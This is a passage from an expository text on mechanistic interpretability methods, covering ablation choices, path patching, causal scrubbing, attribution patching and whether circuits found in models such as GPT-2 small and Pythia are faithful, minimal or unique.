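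Mean ablation preserves the constant part of a component's activation and removes the part that varies. But the average can be unlike any activation the model produces. For example, a head might write one vector when the first name repeats and the opposite vector when the second name repeats. Its average output is close to zero and doesn't indicate which name repeats, even though one of them does in every IOI prompt.

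In resample ablation, each replacement is an activation that the model actually produced, but the combination of activations can still be new. One head may carry the information that "Mary" repeats while another, in the same run, carries the information that "John" does. Resampling can also insert wrong information when the aim is only to remove the right information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at about a third, which is chance, while resampling from athletes who play a different sport reduced it to zero.

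*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless, or it can be "pernicious" and make the model behave in ways that have little to do with its normal mechanism.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic test for spurious patching effects. It fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 standard deviations away. If a flagged patch also has at least 10% of the full effect, the library labels it pernicious. The threshold looks too low, because distance grows with the number of dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small has a 64-dimensional output, and a typical draw from a 64-dimensional normal distribution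 is about 8 standard deviations from the centre by this measure, so the test would flag almost every ordinary activation. A large effect also doesn't show that the effect is spurious.

Another response is to prove that a circuit stays close to the full model for every replacement value the model could produce within a continuous range of inputs, rather than relying on a single value. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this with verification software in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, so far only for vision models.

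Mean ablation remains common despite its known faults. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that it can take a model outside its normal range, has an unpredictable effect on performance, and removes variation the model may need. The paper uses it anyway because, in early experiments, activation patching gave good scores more easily but produced less complete and less satisfying circuits. Because those good scores were easy to get, they were weak evidence for the circuits.

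### How far faithfulness scores move

Miller and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of ablation method affects the faithfulness of a fixed circuit. They list six decisions: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier papers they compared each made a different combination of these choices.

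For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Other reasonable methods gave some scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone ranks the right name above the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model does, and a negative score means that it ranks the wrong name higher.

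Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating at every token position lowered it, and resampling instead of averaging generally did too. Ablating connections at the specified positions matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit most closely, but the median score for this method was well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find concerning. Small details also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages and was higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

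Part of the variation in scores comes from how one averages over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is over 500%, because dividing by 0.1 gives the second prompt a ratio of 1,000%.

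Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit could match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no right ablation method, because the ablation helps to define the task. They accept that some choices are wrong, since someone whose claim is about a set of connections should ablate connections. Their example is a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which reports at each position what proportion of the characters so far were "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation,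 which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

An earlier benchmark tested search methods that used resample ablation against a correct answer defined by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and had every method search over connections, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only what chooses between the names.

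Newer models show the same sensitivity. In 2026, Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from different subsets of a task's prompts. Under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on prompts from their own subset, and this advantage was significant in every model. It was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. The zero-ablation result is weak support for this, because accuracy in the larger models had fallen to 2% or less, leaving almost no room for an advantage to appear. Mean ablation is the fairer test, although the shared core of the circuits also collapsed under it.

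Some conclusions depend less on the choice of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small to find the IOI circuit's backup heads and got similar results with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements. Researchers can test whether a finding survives a change of ablation, usually with little effort.

### Backup behaviour and null results

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports backup behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, similar to that of the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers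 respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer on the top answer's logit was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer raised the logit by more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit, lowered it by less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that had added 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

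Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which favors networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

A null ablation result therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. The intact model may use the component on every prompt but have a backup that replaces it after ablation, as in the first row of the two-head table. Alternatively, the component may have no effect on the output even in the intact model, because a later layer always erases what it writes. Total effect alone cannot distinguish these two cases, but direct effects measured before and after the ablation can, because a backup's direct effect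 grows only when the original is ablated.

Backup components are hard to find by ablating one thing at a time, since they do little until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well two ways of ranking heads identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The score is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

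Ablating one component at a time can also make a component look more important than it is. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which three components feed an output. The first carries the answer, and the other two carry the same irrelevant signal, which cancels at the output. Removing just one of those two breaks the output because nothing cancels the other, but removing both leaves the output correct.

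More recent work suggests that later layers adjust even in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. Changing how strongly one layer contributed also changed the strength of the next layer's correction. In these models, then, an ablation removes both a contribution and some of the correction that would have followed it. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so experience with the IOI circuit may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation.

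### Random controls

A large ablation effect is evidence for a particular circuit only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of ablating other sets of heads of the same size. Removing any 26 of a model's 144 heads would probably damage its answers. Suppose that ablating a 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 3. This is evidence for that circuit if random sets of 26 heads lower it by between 0 and 1. If they often lower it by 3 as well, the experiment shows only that the model depends on most of its heads.

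The control has to match the circuit in type as well as size. The first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly affects the output on almost any task, so a control set that included it could make a real circuit of heads look unremarkable. A control set of single neurons would make nearly any set of heads look important. For the same reason, the control should use the same replacement value and preferably heads from similar layers. Several random sets are better than one, since replacing a single set could have unusually little effect.

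Claims of sufficiency need a control too. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which searched for circuits in Llama models for low-resource languages, compared its circuits with other sets of heads, including one labelled "near-zero". Under zero ablation, the near-zero heads of the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest faithfulness of any set on several languages, yet removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that redundancy could explain this, or that ablating everything else may have removed heads that interfered with the task. Someone who measured only faithfulness might have called the near-zero heads the circuit.

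Even a matched random set of heads is too weak a control if the researcher chose the circuit by its effect on the same prompts, because the best few of 144 heads will outperform a random few partly by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure on data in which the labels within each pair are exchangeable, to measure how large an effect selection alone would produce. A circuit that beats this control may still not be the smallest or the only set of heads that would work.

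### The narrowest supported claim

Suppose a researcher denoises head 9.9 on 500 IOI prompt pairs and finds an effect of 0.20, well above that of random heads from the same layer. Joshi and colleagues would allow the claim that intervening here changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. With those conditions filled in, the claim is: "In GPT-2 small, on 500 prompt pairs from these templates that differ only in which name repeats, putting head 9.9's clean output into the corrupted run restored on average 20% of the logit difference between the two names, compared with 1% for randomly chosen heads in the same layer." The result does not show that the model needs the head, because the researcher did not also noise it. Nor does it show that the head computes anything. Mechanistic Validity compares this to cutting a wire, which stops a signal that the wire only carried.

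## Evidence about connections between components

Patching one head at a time is poor evidence for the arrows between components in a circuit diagram. Suppose noising head A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, and noising a later head B does the same. The two heads might each add 2 independently, or A might feed B, which adds 2, while the other 2 comes from elsewhere in the model. Denoising one head at a time can't distinguish these cases, because in both cases denoising either head raises the corrupted run's logit difference from 0 to 2. Noising A and B together would leave 0 if they work independently and 2 if A feeds B. But a backup head could also keep the combined drop small, and the result wouldn't show whether A's signal reaches B directly or through a third head.

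A head can also matter only because of the signals it receives. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a module may look critical under activation patching because it aggregates or amplifies signals from earlier modules. To test whether this is the case, researchers have to intervene on the signal between two components.

### Path patching step by step

Path patching needs a sender, a receiver and two prompts. In the IOI experiments of Wang and colleagues, the sender is an attention head. The receiver is another head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream. The procedure has three steps:

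1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the other prompt and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only the recorded input at the receiver. The sender has its original output again, and everything after the receiver runs as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified run.

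Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the sender's changed output from reaching the receiver through them. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so a "direct" connection here can pass through MLP blocks but not through other attention heads. In a graph that treats MLP blocks as nodes, the same connection may consist of several edges.

A simple example has three heads in a chain. A writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B reads A's output and writes twice that number. C reads both A and B and writes their sum. The logit difference is A's output plus C's, so it is 1 + 3 = 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the effect of putting A's corrupted output into the clean run.

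| Where A's corrupted signal goes | Logit difference (A + C) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 |
| Only to the logits | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 |
| Only to C | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Only to B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives A's total effect, which is 4. Path patching splits this into a direct effect of 1 on the logits and an indirect effect of 3. Of the indirect effect, 1 goes through C alone and 2 goes through B and then C. The parts add up because the example is linear, but in a real model they often won't.

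This separation explains why, in the IOI results, patching the Name Movers' direct connections to the logits had a large effect, but ablating all three heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The path-patching experiment froze the backup heads, so they could not compensate as they could under ablation.

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that feed the Name Movers' queries and found the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching all four connections at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from the right name and towards the first "John". They did not run the same search on the Name Movers' keys and values, because they judged those inputs unlikely to carry much task-specific information. A connection's effect can also depend on which input it uses, so a single arrow between two classes of heads can hide opposing effects. For example, Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the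 right answer through the S-Inhibition heads' values but appear to work against it through their keys.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues generalised the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They rewrite the model's graph so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The researcher then gives the original prompt to the paths they think matter and a different prompt to every other path. If the researcher is right, the output should not change.

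They score a list by the proportion it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths get the other prompt}}{\text{average change when every path does}}$$

Suppose we claim that only the route from A through B and C matters in the three-head chain. With every other route corrupted, the logits receive 0 from A and 2 from C, so the logit difference drops from 4 to 2. Corrupting everything would lower it by 4, so the claim explains 50% of the effect.

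Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. In that account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses that record to find which token followed the current one when it last appeared. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads on its loss (a measure of prediction error).

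The figure rose to 48.6% once the induction heads could also read what first-layer heads had copied from their own positions, and to 55.2% once they could match several recent tokens instead of one. The researchers then noticed that one of the two heads also tends to repeat earlier tokens whether or not the preceding text matches, and adding the paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%. The well-known connection was real, but it accounted for less than half of what these heads did on ordinary text.

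A high score, like a high faithfulness score, shows that the listed paths are enough but doesn't show that the list is complete. A list of every path in the model would score 100%, so the score means little unless we also know how many paths are listed.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where a signal travels. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), also tests claims about what the signal carries. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about the whole computation, including what information each part contributes. The hypothesis determines which activations should be interchangeable, and the researcher then swaps them.

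For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the Duplicate Token heads send the S-Inhibition heads the position where the repeated name first occurred, and no other information. The Duplicate Token heads' outputs should be interchangeable between any two prompts in which that position is the same, even if all the names differ. To test this, the researcher swaps in outputs from such prompts and replaces everything the hypothesis leaves out with activations from random prompts. If the model then does much worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis doesn't cover what information the signals carry.

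Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tested hypotheses about induction in a small language model and about a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. When a hypothesis passes, the model has kept its average score on the tested prompts without the information that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A false hypothesis can also pass, and *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes two ways this can happen.

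One problem is that changes in loss can cancel out when averaged across prompts. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 1 on every prompt, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 0.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the rest. Both averages are 1, so the hypothesis appears to explain everything, even though scrubbing changed the loss on every prompt. The average absolute change per prompt would reveal the problem, since it is 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues has the same weakness because it compares two averages.

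The other is vagueness. A hypothesis that treats a large part of the model as one box can pass if it gets the box's inputs and outputs right. If the box sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting algorithm it uses unless the hypothesis divides the algorithm into steps and assigns them to different parts of the model. A commenter on the post replied that this isn't a problem if researchers record exactly which nodes their hypothesis makes claims about. That would prevent overclaiming, but the connections inside the box would remain untested.

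### Automated search

All of these tests need a hypothesis, and testing every possible connection by hand is impractical. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it inserts the corrupted signal and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and continues with the smaller graph.

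Each removal is an intervention, but its effect depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the finished circuit shows only one of the two routes. ACDC is also slow because it tests each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small in a separate run.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the model's score as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to that activation. The true patching effect is on the left, and the estimate is on the right:

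$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score $M$ changes with the activation $a$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit using this gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Results in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, support the value of attribution methods.

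### When gradient estimates fail

Attribution patching assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the score is $M(a) = a + 3a^2$ and patching moves the activation $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 4, but the slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives 1. Integrated gradients is based on averaging the slope over the whole interval, which gives 4.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with true patching effects on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on IOI, and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Part of the difference between tasks may come from how the prompts were corrupted, because the researchers swapped names in the IOI prompts but inserted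 random tokens in the factual ones.

The errors in the estimates came mostly from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates much worse.

Zhang and Wang therefore compute a reliability score from the whole network:

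$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the example above, $\tilde R$ is 6/2 = 3, so the first omitted term is three times as large as the estimate. On one 410-million-parameter model, a cut-off of 0.3 for $\tilde R$ flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much, so $\tilde R$ is better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

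Adding the missing term often reduces the error. A version that applies this correction in five steps cut the error from 18% to 3% on IOI in GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in the 410-million-parameter model.

A large error in attribution patching can cause a component to be left out of a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A search that kept only the top 26 heads would have missed it. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a Previous Token head. The second label is more reliable because Wang and colleagues traced the head's connection to the Induction heads' keys.

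These figures are for heads, neurons and MLP outputs. EAP relies on the same linear approximation and can fail for the same reason, but Zhang and Wang did not measure how often it fails. Accuracy on components also may not carry over to edges. GIM, a gradient method aimed at edge-level scores, estimated component effects less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

An edge found by EAP or EAP-IG is therefore a candidate. Its effect has been estimated without replacing the signal on the edge, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller, or have the opposite sign. Path patching the edge measures the true effect for the chosen prompts and metric. Where they can, Sun and colleagues screen edges with gradient scores and then test them by exact replacement. Rechecking only the top-ranked edges would catch overestimates but miss underestimates like head 4.11,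 so it makes sense to test a random sample of low-ranked edges too.

The direct test also needs enough prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives confidence intervals for patching effects scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the simplest interval has a margin of about ±0.10 with 200 prompt pairs and ±0.05 with 738. Methods that account for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments. The ordinary interval is invalid if researchers keep checking the result and stop once it looks good, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid in that case. On IOI circuits, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. However, Asiaee's patching score sets negative effects to zero, which would hide the Negative Name Movers.

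### Statistical tests of published circuits

Individually tested edges may still not form a good circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied five tests to published circuits, treating each circuit as a set of edges. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points.
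- Independence: once the researchers have knocked out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit. One unnecessary edge is enough to fail.

The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. It passes the partial necessity test if, for at least 90% of random circuits of the same size, knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out the random one. The random circuits can be drawn from the whole model or only from the edges outside the circuit. Drawing them only from outside the circuit makes the tests easier to pass.

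The two synthetic circuits passed all three strict tests. The four from trained models did less well:

| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit beat the model) | Failed (3%) | Failed (24%) | Failed (7%) | Failed (10%) |
| Independence | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Minimality | Passed | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
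| Sufficiency (size of the random circuits it beat, as a share of the model) | Passed (30%) | Passed (90%) | Passed (90%) | Passed (30%) |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The paper's main text reports that it did, but an appendix states that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed, and that more than half of the docstring circuit's edges were insignificant.

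The induction circuit did best, but it comes from a two-layer toy model, and its pass on the independence test is weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes that test when researchers detect no relationship, which is more likely with little data, and the induction dataset had only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

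Shi and colleagues found that the Greater-Than and IOI circuits were not minimal. They could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit had passed a weaker minimality test by Wang and colleagues, but that test covered only heads, not edges.

The partial necessity results may also overstate the damage caused by losing the circuit. When the researchers replaced signals with those from a corrupted prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing every signal probably just produces the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit's signals mixes two prompts in a way the model never encounters. That mixture may itself do some of the damage.

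## Whether the circuit found is the only one

The tests in the previous section compare a circuit with the full model or with random circuits, but not with the best alternative circuit. Many other subgraphs could therefore be equally faithful. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so the number of its possible subgraphs has almost 10,000 digits, and a circuit search covers very few of these subgraphs.

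Showing that a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal supports calling it a circuit for the task, but doesn't show that it is the only one. Suppose a model's answer always passes through head X, which can get the information it needs from either head A or head B. The circuit made of A and X can do the task alone. Removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, because X is gone, and the circuit fails if it loses either head. The same is true of the circuit made of B and X.

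### Counting the explanations of a toy network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every candidate circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

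They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activity. The 85 circuits averaged 536 such readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

Some researchers work in the opposite order, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on and the second off, or the reverse". To test whether a network implements one of these, they choose neurons to stand for an intermediate step, swap in those neurons' activity from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

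As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the sparsest circuit did not single one out.

These counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, since two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection. XOR is also a very small behaviour to explain, with only four input combinations. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its components, which might leave fewer competing explanations for any one task. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone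 who thinks the problem disappears at scale should demonstrate it.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough for some purposes, even if another would work equally well. That position is reasonable, but a researcher who takes it can no longer claim to have found how the model does the task.

### Rival circuits for IOI

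GPT-2 small has too many subgraphs to enumerate, but researchers can search for other circuits that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a circuit search on IOI, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

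This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Their 20 penalised searches also partly converged. Only 11 edges were common to all the circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core, but random circuits this small would almost never have a single edge in common across 20 runs. The 11 edges alone were also enough to produce the right answer on more than 90% of prompts.

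It is less clear that they converged on how the model works. Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which reached 86.7% accuracy. These run from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7, and from there to the output. Head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, so it lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With its query and key inputs cut, the head can't attend selectively to either name. If it spreads its attention over the whole sentence, it picks up "John" twice and "Mary" once, and so lowers John's logit more. The circuit would then produce the right answer, "Mary", through a shortcut that exists only because the ablation removed everything else.

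Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy above 99%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none is indispensable. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. This drop is hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain that one cut already breaks.

They argue that if many edges each add a little to the score for the right name, many different subsets will have nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter as long as the right name stays ahead. On this account, the number of rival circuits depends on how much the circuit has to reproduce. One of their comparisons supports this. Circuits found by a search method called Edge Pruning had a lowest pairwise overlap of 0.06 when they only had to choose the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations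 when a network had more gates to compute.

Ordinary search methods can also find more than one circuit. ACDC tests the edges of the heads in each layer in numerical order, but the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common.

### Whether different circuits compute differently

Two circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. For example, the circuits A–X and B–X might carry the same information to X. Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a task while keeping the task fixed.

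In their copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. They drew all the words in a prompt from the same band, except in a control condition that mixed the bands. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each combination of the five conditions, three sets of prompts per condition, and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

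The circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any one of the 75 left accuracy below 0.5%.

The table shows how much the circuits overlapped, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It also shows how well the universal core (the edges found in all five conditions) worked alone, and how well the remaining edges transferred between bands.

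| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Core's share of circuit accuracy | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But circuits from the same band also differed a great deal, especially in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions. These circuits still did equally well on one another's prompts, so the difference in edges alone doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

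Transfer efficiency asks whether the edges outside the core help mainly on their own band. The researchers added a band's edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.756 on the edges' own band and 0.733 on the others, or 97% as large. That percentage would have been near zero if the edges served only rare words.

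The test seems to have added everything outside the core, although Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. In all five models, the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add everything outside the core, it shows that whole circuits transfer, which is still evidence against separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the edges unique to one band are useful on the others.

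The average also doesn't show that transfer worked better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, this difference reversed in four of the five models, with transfer efficiency of 94% to 99%.

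The best evidence for one shared mechanism comes from larger cores with a looser criterion for including edges. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. The universal core also contained a disproportionate number of the heads expected to do the copying. In the largest model, it contained all 25 heads that attended to the answer as induction heads do.

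In another experiment, which did not use the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band and put it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that write their answers in the same format would also produce this result.

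### A control with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

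Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the two rules used different parts of the model. In six models, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged the memorised answers but not copying.

In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, with a transfer efficiency of about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms that are this separate. It might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their heads. It might also miss two that use the same edges at different token positions, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all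 positions together.

### How the comparison is made

Most circuit studies would not have found what Makou and colleagues found, because of how they score circuits. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search selects three of them. Edge-level scoring keeps only those three. Source-level scoring keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge, so the circuit it scores is much larger than the one the search selected.

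In the largest Pythia model, the universal core had an accuracy of about 12% when scored by edge and about 97% when scored by source. This was the largest difference observed, at 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Source-level scoring would have made the core in the largest model look like a nearly complete circuit. A faithfulness score for a list of heads is therefore not evidence about the particular connections drawn between them.

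Comparisons between models are just as sensitive to method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. They asked whether an ordinary model shared a circuit with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

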